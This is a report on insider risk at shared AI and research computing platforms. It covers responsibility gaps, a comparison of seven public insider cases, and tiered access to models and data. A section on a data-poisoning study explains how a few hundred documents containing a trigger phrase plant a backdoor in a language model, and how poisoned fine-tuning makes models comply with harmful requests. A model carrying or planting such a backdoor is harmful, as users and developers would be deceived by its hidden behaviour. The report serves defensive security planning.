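# Insider risk on shared research platforms with many temporary users

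## Shared research platforms and why their temporary users are insiders

A shared research platform is a computing service that one organisation, the operator, runs for many outside researchers. The operator grants access to the platform, which may offer supercomputer time, advanced AI models, sensitive data such as health records, or a mixture of these. Most users do not work for the operator. They are students, visiting academics, fellows, interns, contractors and outside evaluators, and many need access for only a few weeks or months. Those who do are temporary users, and the university, company or programme that employs or sponsors them is their home institution.

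Temporary users cannot do their research unless the operator trusts them with something valuable. Any of them could misuse their access, make an expensive mistake, or have their account taken over. Security specialists call the chance of such harm insider risk.

### Insiders and insider risk

Until May 2023, the British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on personnel security, defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. This definition required bad intent, but NPSA's research had found that people with legitimate access also cause harm without meaning to. The old wording also failed to distinguish everyone on the inside from the few who become a threat. NPSA now defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's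 resources. It uses "insider threat" for a person or group who intends to cause harm or is likely to, and "insider risk" for the likelihood and impact of harm from anything an insider does or fails to do.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in almost the same way. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes contractors and anyone to whom the organisation has given a computer or network access among its examples. A doctoral student with a three-month allocation on a national supercomputer is therefore an insider from the first login, though the term does not imply wrongdoing. Both definitions also cover people who have left the organisation.

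Malicious insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance. CISA includes among them people who take proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers, a motive early-career researchers can have as much as anyone else. Some malicious insiders work with an outsider who has recruited them. Careless insiders cause harm unintentionally, through either negligence or accident, which CISA treats separately. Negligent people usually know the rules but ignore them, for example by putting off security updates. An accident might be mistyping an email address and sending a confidential file to a competitor. More training may help prevent accidents, but it will do little to stop people from ignoring rules they already know.

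CISA has no separate type for an account in the wrong hands. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, does treat compromised insiders as a category of their own in comments to Security Magazine. On a research platform the category needs dividing further:

- With a stolen account, the rightful holder is a victim and may not know.
- With a lent account, the holder has broken a rule, often just to help a colleague.
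- With an account that someone obtained under a false identity, the operator handed the credentials to the wrong person at the start, so a password check at login will find nothing amiss.

Lending an account can lead to leaks, though it may sound like the mildest of these. In two of the three leaks in UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), data left through colleagues' accounts, according to the leaders of the projects concerned.

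Operators forbid account sharing. Under BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs the UK's largest public AI supercomputer, each user ID belongs to one person on one project. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) of ACCESS, a US programme that allocates research computers, has a similar rule and also bars automated processes that the user did not start. This does not bar an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, if the account holder launched it. The agent then works with that person's permissions, and its actions may appear in the logs under that person's name.

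### The main kinds of platform

National computing programmes are the most open. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers and teachers with computers, data and models that agencies and companies supply. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, reported a total of over 800 research projects in September 2026. An earlier count in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* included 6,000 students. Both totals are cumulative from the launch in 2024, so fewer projects and students have access on any one day.

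Many NAIRR users have only short-term access by design. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets a 12-month limit for using an award. It also offers a start-up option of up to three months, with a decision from reviewers within two weeks. All users must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, though only a few of the resources require US citizenship. The guidance includes a sample request for a class of 150 students over 18 weeks, so a single approval can give 150 people access.

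The British counterpart is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its Isambard-AI machine supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, or roughly four users per project, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Newcomers can use the "Gateway" route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from UKRI, the national research funder. It offers up to 10,000 hours of processor time, which a project must use within three months, equivalent to running four or five specialised AI chips day and night. A member of the delivery team gives each application a light-touch review, and successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying.

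Trusted research environments hold data that is too sensitive to hand out. Approved researchers analyse it inside a closed system and can take out only results that have been checked. In the United States, the All of Us programme gives nearly 23,000 registered researchers access to health records and genetic data, according to Becaris Publishing's *NIH expands All of Us*. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from volunteers, has tens of thousands of users. Its platform applied the closed-system model loosely. Rules and technical controls restricted downloads of participants' data, but the UK Biobank committee found that nobody checked the files researchers took out as results.

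AI companies give outsiders access in several ways. Fellows and interns typically work inside the company for a few months under a member of staff, and may use internal tools or unreleased models. Outside researchers more often get an account for sending queries to a model that stays on the company's servers. Among the pilot contributions that NSF lists, Anthropic offered 10 researchers on climate-related projects access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. A query account exposes far less than working inside the company does, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of a scheme's risk.

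### What changes when users are temporary

A manager who has worked with someone for years has a fair idea of how that person normally behaves, but a three-month stay gives them only about 60 working days to learn this. If everyone stays exactly three months, the average user on the platform at any moment arrived six weeks ago. Temporary users also bring habits from another laboratory. They may work at odd hours because their team is in another time zone, or copy large files because their old system required it. Either could look like preparation for theft to someone who doesn't know how they normally work. Yearly controls have little effect on these users. ACCESS, for example, asks people to accept its policy again every 12 months, so a three-month user sees it once.

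Temporary users also have weak ties to the operator. Their pay, promotion and references come from their home institution, and the operator's main sanction is to end access that would soon end anyway. UKRI requires a project's lead to hold an employment contract that outlasts the project, which gives the home institution some leverage over the lead throughout. The requirement doesn't cover the other three or so people on a typical project, who may have no such contract.

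These are arguments about what an operator can see and do. They do not imply that temporary users are less honest than permanent staff.

Shared research platforms can have much higher turnover than organisations with permanent staff. If a platform has 500 places, all of them full, and users stay three months on average, each place changes hands four times a year. That means 2,000 people arrive and 2,000 leave each year, or about eight arrivals and eight departures every working day. An organisation with 500 permanent staff who stay five years on average would have 100 arrivals a year, or about two a week.

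Each hour of checking per newcomer adds 2,000 staff hours a year, which is more than one full-time post. If accounts stay open for a week after their holders leave, about 40 live accounts at any moment belong to people who have gone. The official definitions cover anyone who once had access, so the number of insiders keeps growing. After three years there have been about 6,000 departures, compared with 500 people currently logged in.

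### Who is responsible for what

An operator would need a large staff to check 2,000 strangers a year closely, so operators pass much of the work to others. On Isambard-AI, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs the machine, the University of Bristol is the contracting party, and UKRI awards computing time. The division of responsibilities below comes from UKRI's call, BriCS's *Managing awards and projects* and *Shared Responsibility Model*, and the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*.

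| Task | Who does it on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing three-month projects | UKRI and a government department |
| Adding people to a project and doing due diligence on them | The project lead, who cannot delegate it |
| Complying with export control and national security law | The home institution |
| Securing hardware, software, networks and facilities | BriCS |
| Securing data and applications, and watching them for incidents | Users |
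| Removing people | The project lead; the university can also suspend or close accounts |
| Covering third-party claims that arise from use | The home institution |

A project lead knows the team far better than a computing centre does, and an employer can check a work history that the centre never sees. Giving each of them some responsibility is reasonable by itself, but the problem lies in the gaps between those responsibilities.

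The project lead, a scientist who wants the new colleague to start work, is responsible for vetting that person before they get access. Under BriCS's published rules, a lead who adds someone confirms the "required due diligence" and accepts responsibility for what that person does. ACCESS likewise makes principal investigators responsible for "properly vetting" everyone they add and for making sure that each account belongs to the intended person. Neither document specifies what a lead should check or how. BriCS normally accepts only professional email addresses from approved institutions, a useful filter that ties each user to an employer but gives the operator little other information about the user.

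The funder, UKRI, does not fill the gap. It scores Gateway applications on fit with the programme, expected outputs and support for government priorities. Applicants list their team, but assessors do not score the list. UKRI also expects projects to follow its principles on due diligence in research partnerships, which leaves that due diligence to the applicants.

The contract is also weak because each new user accepts the University of Bristol's terms on behalf of their home institution and warrants that they have authority to do so. A visiting student may not have that authority, and the institution may not know that it has taken on liability for its users' conduct. If someone copies a dataset, an indemnity can provide compensation but can't undo the copying. The university limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases.

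BriCS monitors the infrastructure, and users monitor their own data and applications. This split helps against outside attackers, whom users have every reason to report, but not against a user who is the attacker. The university keeps records of use and can halt a program or limit a data transfer, so the operator has some means to act if it notices misuse. The operator also relies on project leads remembering to remove people who leave. The home institution knows when a contract ends, but the operator may learn of it only when the lead removes the person. On Isambard-AI, a lead can set a date for automatic removal, which is an easy fix when the leaving date is known in advance.

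Other platforms divide the work differently. All of Us requires the home institution to sign an agreement first, according to guidance from ORAU, a US university consortium. Individuals then verify their identity, complete training and sign a code of conduct. Because the institution and the person both make commitments, neither can easily claim not to have known. The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model* covers FRIDGE, a system for running a trusted research environment on another organisation's machines. Under this model, the body that allocates computing time judges whether the project is suitable, while the host keeps its tenants apart and maintains the hardware. The organisation that runs the environment accredits researchers and manages what leaves it. That organisation is better placed to do this than a project lead, because it answers for the data and has no stake in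 one team's deadline.

Even a clear contract with a home institution covers only the people the operator knows about. UK Biobank's agreements were with research institutions, and one of the people who took data out was a temporary employee whom nobody had registered on the project.

### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can admit someone who then does harm, or it can wrong a harmless person by shutting them out, delaying them or damaging their reputation. Tighter checks usually make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. The UK Biobank committee described this trade-off in terms of the data, saying that access always carries some risk and that restricting it reduces both the risk and the research value.

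In 2026, UK Biobank suspended every researcher's access to its platform after the leaks, and the platform was still closed when the committee reported in June. UK Biobank acknowledged in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* that this had "serious consequences for researchers". The closure was defensible because anyone with an account could have taken data out the same way, but nearly all of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong.

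The harm from wrongful exclusion is harder to see than the harm from a leak. A leak leads to an inquiry and a report, but there is no record when a student gives up after a two-month wait, or when a project lead quietly stops inviting colleagues from certain countries because the export rules look risky. Operators who want to know how often this happens have to deliberately count refusals, delays and unfounded suspensions.

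## What insiders have done in AI companies and research laboratories

Court filings, official investigations and company statements describe a small number of insider cases in some detail. The seven compared here range from a conviction at trial to accusations that no court has tested. Legal status matters even in the best-known case, in which a jury convicted a Google engineer of economic espionage but the judge later threw out that part of the verdict.

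### Engineers who copied files before leaving

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the models that ran on them, according to the indictment described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began setting up his own.

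Google discovered the copying only after Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, officials learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They cut off his network access, searched his activity history and found the uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier. Google had a usable record of the theft for all that time, but its automated controls had not stopped the transfers, and nobody searched the record until news from outside the company prompted them to.

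A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him on the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He was appealing in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

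The Wire China reported that Ding's lawyers had argued he copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anybody. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence against the espionage counts, but it should worry operators, because the theft still went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies.

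An earlier Google case came to light by accident. Anthony Levandowski, a founding member of the company's self-driving car project, left Google in January 2016 after almost nine years to start a business that Uber soon bought. Waymo, which grew out of the project, alleged in a 2017 lawsuit that he had downloaded about 14,000 files the month before he resigned. Waymo became more suspicious about a year after the downloads, when a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence.

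xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved much faster against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had joined in 2024 and helped to develop its Grok models. In a civil complaint of August 2025, xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files to a personal device in late July, days before he resigned, after accepting a job at OpenAI. The company said that its security logs had revealed the copying and that Li had admitted taking files when its lawyers met him. It filed suit about five weeks after the alleged copying. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the position while a case proceeds and is not a finding that he stole anything.

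If xAI's account is right, it used its logs to detect copying within weeks, while Google had failed to do so in 19 months. Both companies recorded what their engineers did, so the difference was when someone examined the records. Checking recent transfers whenever someone resigns would probably have caught Levandowski's downloads. It might have caught Ding too, but most of his uploads were more than seven months old by then, and a check limited to the last few weeks of network traffic could have missed them.

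### Sabotaged training runs and stolen computing time

An insider can also do damage without taking any information. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models in a research project. The intern was a postgraduate student in the team that builds technology for ByteDance's advertising business. According to a later company notice, he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance said he denied responsibility and blamed another intern.

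In November 2024 ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and asked for a public apology. The amount is the company's own estimate of its loss. Social media reports had put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 processors. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its main language models.

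The weakness described in the allegation is common on shared platforms. People on one research team often share code, storage and a job queue, so a member who can improve a colleague's training run can usually sabotage it too. Because training runs also crash or give poor results for innocent reasons, a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before suspecting sabotage. ByteDance's account implies that the boundaries inside the project failed but those between projects worked.

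Insiders can misuse computing time without interfering with anyone else's files. In a March 2014 report to Congress, NSF's inspector general described a researcher who had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, a cryptocurrency that people can earn by supplying computing power. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

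The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but both universities concluded that nobody had authorised the work. They ended the researcher's access, and NSF suspended the researcher from receiving funding from any federal agency. The inspector general did not publish the person's name or length of service, so it is unclear whether this was a temporary user. A month earlier, Harvard had found someone mining dogecoin, another cryptocurrency, on its research cluster and had permanently barred that person from using it.

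Users can mine cryptocurrency on a platform like this without breaking in, because they already have a valid account and an allocation of computing time. The offence is using that time for something other than the approved project. An operator can notice that a program does not match the project, but a fixed allocation, such as the small ones on the British Gateway route, limits the loss even when nobody notices.

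### A recorder in an executive meeting room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025, of installing it. Cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there, according to the complaint summarised in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

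Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan had entered no reported plea by mid-October, according to Constantin (2026) in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. At that point, prosecutors had not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign government, and had not disclosed what the device captured.

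In a later memo arguing for detention, prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He held a one-way ticket there for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to begin, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model.

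Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, then on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. On 25 November the government asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* listed a hearing on that request for 3 December.

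OpenAI found the recorder quickly, whoever planted it, and its cameras gave investigators somewhere to start. The weak point was the room's physical security, since someone was able to install a device there and leave without being challenged. Limits on downloads or on access to model weights would not have prevented this, because executives say much aloud that they never put in a file. Companies that host fellows and visiting researchers face the same risk if a badge for the building also opens its meeting rooms.

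### Visitors and their hosts at a high-security laboratory

Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg handles some of the most dangerous viruses known, including Ebola. Xiangguo Qiu had worked there since 2003 and led its section on vaccines and antiviral treatments. Her husband, Keding Cheng, was a biologist there. Both were government employees with security clearances and supervised visiting students and researchers, some from China.

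The Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the laboratory, became concerned in 2018. Canada's intelligence service had raised questions about staff there, and the agency learned that a Chinese patent listed Qiu as an inventor. It removed the couple and Qiu's students from the laboratory in July 2019 and dismissed both scientists in January 2021. The government released the investigation files in February 2024 after a long dispute with Parliament.

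According to those files, the intelligence service concluded that Qiu had concealed close relationships with Chinese institutions, lied about them to investigators and deliberately passed scientific knowledge and materials to China. Investigators also concluded that Cheng had broken the rules for supervising visitors, some of whom had tried to take laboratory materials out of the building. An employer and an intelligence service made these findings, and both apply a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. Police had been investigating since 2019, but neither scientist had been charged when the files came out.

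Much public discussion of the case centred on the live Ebola and Nipah viruses that Qiu helped send to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in March 2019. The laboratory's management had approved the shipment, so it is poor evidence of an insider acting alone.

The visitors' position is the most instructive part for an operator of a shared platform. They had restricted access and were supposed to have an escort, but the escort was their host, who had invited them and depended on their work. When the host ignored the rules, the restriction was largely unenforced. Project leads on Isambard-AI face the same conflict of interest.

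### The cases side by side

In the table, "alleged" marks conduct that neither a court nor an official inquiry has established.

| Case | Status and time in post | Access held | Conduct | How it came to light, and when | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Permanent; 3 years when copying began | Confidential files on AI data centres | Copied over 2,000 pages | News of an outside role, then logs; 19 months | Convicted of trade-secret theft; a year minus a day; appealing | Logs kept, but searched late |
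| Levandowski, Google | Permanent; almost 9 years | Self-driving car files | Admitted one count of theft; wider copying alleged | A supplier's stray email; about a year | 18 months; pardoned | No effective check at departure |
| Li, xAI | Permanent; over a year | Confidential AI files | Alleged copying | Security logs; within 5 weeks | Temporary court order in a civil suit | Log review worked, on xAI's account |
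| ByteDance intern | Temporary | Team's code and training jobs | Alleged sabotage | Within about 2 months | Dismissed; sued for 8 million yuan | Little protection between teammates |
| NSF-funded supercomputers | Researcher; length of service unpublished | Computing time at two universities | Mined bitcoin | University inquiries; interval unpublished | Lost access; suspended from federal funding | Use did not match approved purpose |
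| Alfozan, OpenAI | Permanent; 14 months | Company offices, but not the meeting room | Alleged hidden recording | Staff found the device; 2 days | Charged; release on bond contested | Room open to intruders; search and cameras worked |
| Qiu and Cheng, Winnipeg | Permanent; Qiu 16 years when removed | Dangerous viruses and research data | Undisclosed ties, transfers to China, unsupervised visitors | Intelligence warning and a patent; interval unclear | Dismissed; uncharged as of February 2024 | Clearance and escort rules failed |

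### What the record suggests about temporary users

The seven cases involve eight main figures. Six were permanent staff, one was an intern, and the bitcoin miner's employment status is unpublished. The intern had already published research with ByteDance colleagues in early 2023, well over a year before the alleged sabotage. None of the eight is known to have arrived on a short placement and immediately started stealing.

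Most of the permanent staff would have passed vetting, and Qiu and Cheng did, since both held government clearances. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, also held one. Ding began talks with a Chinese company three years after Google hired him, so even a perfect check in 2019 could not have found them. Levandowski and Li also made their plans to work elsewhere after they had joined. Prosecutors date Alfozan's Saudi contacts to 2025, the year OpenAI hired him, but knowing an official from one's own country is not misconduct, and a rule against it would exclude many honest people.

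A new arrival has had less time on the platform to develop a grievance or receive a rival's offer, but may bring either from elsewhere. The intern's alleged complaint about resources would be familiar in any busy laboratory. The record therefore supports checking users' conduct during their stay more strongly than it supports longer checks before admission.

Logs contributed to at least two discoveries, but only xAI reported that logs had revealed the conduct without something else prompting a search. Google looked only after learning of a conference talk. A supplier's mistake helped Waymo, OpenAI's staff found a physical object, and the Canadian agency relied partly on an intelligence service. No published account attributes a discovery to a colleague who reported worrying behaviour. Companies may choose not to publish such reports, since they have good reason to protect the identity of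 whoever made them.

The time to discovery matters a great deal when stays are short. If Ding had been on a three-month placement, his access would have ended more than a year before Google found the uploads. An operator that deletes its logs when an account closes, or 90 days later, would by then have had no logs to search. The incidents at OpenAI and ByteDance were discovered sooner, but the first involved a device somebody could find and the second involved training that went wrong. Copying files leaves the originals in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

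In the copying cases, the insider was often about to leave. Levandowski was about to leave when he downloaded his files, and Li allegedly was too. Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Companies with permanent staff can therefore examine people who have given notice. If a company has 500 employees who each stay for five years, and departures are spread evenly, about four are in their final two weeks at any moment, few enough to examine individually.

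On a 500-place platform where everyone stays for three months, the corresponding number is about 77, or 15 per cent of all users. Almost all of them will be properly saving results, finishing papers and moving their own work home, so "leaving soon" is a much weaker warning sign there. But the operator knows the leaving date in advance, as a company does not with a resignation, and can arrange the handover of results before access ends.

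### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The count of six permanent staff and one temporary user doesn't show that temporary users are safer, because it doesn't account for how many people of each kind had similar access, or for how long. If temporary users accounted for one-seventh of that access, one case in seven would be the expected share. If they accounted for one-fiftieth, they would be over-represented about sevenfold. Nobody has published the figures for these organisations.

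The sample is also tiny. Of the seven people whose status is known, one was a temporary user. Even if the seven had been a random sample of all insider cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of temporary users would run from under 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. The sample was not random, because these cases became public only after an organisation noticed something, decided to act and then sued, called in investigators or published an account, and many organisations do none of these things.

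The number of known cases equals the true number multiplied by the proportion that organisations detect and by the proportion of those that become public. If organisations detect half of all incidents and a tenth of those become public, there are 20 incidents for each one in the record. If they detect a tenth and a twentieth of those become public, there are 200. These proportions are invented for illustration, but the known cases don't show which pair is closer to the truth. The record therefore cannot provide a base rate, which is the share of a platform's users who are malicious.

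Suspicions about temporary users are probably less likely to be recorded than suspicions about permanent staff. An employer who suspects a permanent engineer may need formal grounds for dismissal, which produces documents and sometimes a lawsuit, but a host who suspects a visiting student can let the placement lapse. The home institution may hear nothing, and the student may move to another host who doesn't know about the suspicion. A student who is innocent also gets no chance to answer it.

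Prosecutors also skew the public record by favouring cases with valuable secrets, clear intent and a possible link to a foreign state, so it includes few cases of carelessness or of stolen or lent accounts. None of the seven cases is mainly about either problem, yet lent accounts featured in the UK Biobank leaks. The prominence of China and Saudi Arabia in American and Canadian cases partly reflects where investigators look, and some people who come under suspicion turn out to have done nothing wrong. Counting cases from announcements can also mislead. The Justice Department described Ding's conviction as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, but less than seven months later his espionage convictions no longer stood.

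Prevented attempts are missing from the public record as well. If a system stops a user from copying a restricted dataset, the only trace may be a line in a log. Operators that want better evidence than seven public cases could record such attempts, along with false alarms, and share the totals without naming anyone. They would also need to publish how many people had access and for how long, because without those figures the totals would be no easier to interpret than the court cases.

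## Deciding what each user may reach

An operator can limit the damage from a thief, a careless colleague or a stolen account by deciding what each user can reach. This does not require judging anyone's character, which is useful because the operator cannot predict which users will cause harm, and the public record does not show even roughly how many will.

### What users could harm

An operator can start by listing what the platform holds, what someone could do to each item, and whether anyone could repair the damage. On a platform for AI research, the list has at least five entries.

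| Harmful act | What the operator can repair | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Almost nothing | The holder can run, alter and share the model |
| Learning unpublished training methods | Almost nothing | People cannot unlearn a method, though its value fades as rivals discover it |
| Using an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off | Closing the account stops further use | The user keeps whatever the model has already produced |
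| Altering training data, code or a shared model | Clean copies and retraining can restore the work, if someone notices | Lost time, and any tampered copies that outsiders have downloaded |
| Taking personal or licensed data | Compensation may cover a licence holder's loss | People in the records cannot regain their privacy |

Model weights and training methods need different protection, although nobody can recall either once it is out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares what a thief gains from each. Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method is worth little without computers, data and engineers, though a well-equipped thief can apply it to every later model. Weights are a large file on a known set of machines, whereas a method may exist in code, documents and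 people's heads, and some methods are short enough to explain in a conversation.

Training methods are especially hard to protect from temporary users. Visitors who join a research team usually have to learn some of its methods to be useful, and they still know them after they leave. The operator can only control how much each visitor learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive work into compartments and sharing each piece only with the people who need it, so that few people know the whole.

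Permanent harms justify strict prevention, even when it slows research. Where the operator can restore what was lost, backups and quick detection may be enough, and they hinder researchers less. Tampering can be repaired only if someone notices it, and an insider may be able to achieve their aim with a very small change. When it is noticed, tampering looks like the least worrying entry in the table, since ByteDance, for example, could repeat the training runs that it accused its intern of sabotaging.

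### How few documents it takes to tamper with a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much training data an attacker would have to change to give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

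The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, in which case a large model would have been protected by the volume of its training data.

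Reading the data afterwards is unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. Software could easily filter out gibberish, but a more careful attacker would write documents that look normal.

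Writing gibberish on cue is a mild fault, which the team chose because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a more serious fault during fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

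Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor takes little data, but they did not establish how often one would reach the public. They did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that companies give a model before release, and they found earlier studies on this inconclusive. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

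The fine-tuning result is the more worrying one for an operator with many visitors. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could join them. A visitor who can edit a shared dataset has much the same opportunity to tamper with it. Most project members only need to read the data, so an operator can let two or three of them make changes and give everyone else read-only access. This barely affects the others' work, and it leaves only a few people to ask when something goes wrong.

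The team thanked Isambard-AI for computing time. Legitimate safety research can therefore involve making poisoned files on a shared platform, and an operator who found them without knowing about the project could easily mistake them for sabotage.

### From released models to the weights file

An access tier is a level of access with its own entry conditions and usage limits. An operator can offer four tiers for AI models.

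The narrowest level of access covers only released models, which are enough for many research projects. Anyone can already use these models, so a user who misbehaves gains little beyond free computing time.

The next kind of access lets the user send queries to an unreleased model and receive answers through an interface, while the model stays on the operator's machines. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. A fuller version of this access shows the user more than the final answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models generate while working through a problem.

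Some researchers need to fine-tune a model or examine its internal calculations, which an ordinary interface hides. The operator can let them do this on its own machines without handing over the model's weights. This tier is still risky because, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, someone can teach a model to comply with harmful requests without holding its weights. But the operator keeps control of the altered model and can delete it.

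The widest tier gives users access to the model's weights file. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that reproducing another team's test may require the weights, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The operator can often run the test on its own machines, so the user may not need to take the file away. Researchers developing a general method can often use a model whose weights are already public.

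Access tiers should apply to each asset separately. A geneticist may need restricted health records but only a released model, while someone studying a model's internals may need no personal data. If an operator gives each person a single overall rank, both will get access they don't need.

### A platform with 1,000 users

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users whose access needs differ as shown below. The figures are invented, but most users of a general research service plausibly need little access.

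| Access | Users who need exactly this | Users with at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | 850 | 1,000 |
| Unreleased models through an interface | 120 | 150 |
| Fine-tuning and inspection on the operator's machines | 25 | 30 |
| The weights file | 5 | 5 |

If the platform has only one kind of account, every account must allow copying the weights, because five people need them. All 1,000 users can then copy the weights, and all of them need the strictest checks. With four tiers, only 150 people can access an unreleased model, 30 can alter one or look inside it, and five can copy its weights. A thief who takes over a random account then has a 1 in 200 chance of getting the weights.

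Reserving thorough checks for the widest tiers also saves a large amount of staff time. Suppose an intake has 1,000 users, a basic check takes one hour and a thorough one takes ten. Checking everyone thoroughly would take 10,000 hours. Checking the 30 people in the two widest tiers thoroughly and the other 970 briefly would take 1,270. If users stay for three months, the operator repeats this four times a year, so the yearly totals are 40,000 hours and about 5,000, or roughly 24 full-time posts and three. Fewer honest users would be wrongly flagged, too. If a thorough check wrongly raises a concern about one honest person in 50, it would do so for about 20 people in each intake of 1,000, but for fewer than one, on average, among the 30.

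The five can do as much damage as before, and an outsider who wants the weights will target them instead of picking an account at random. The table also leaves out the operator's system administrators, who may be able to reach everything and should be counted.

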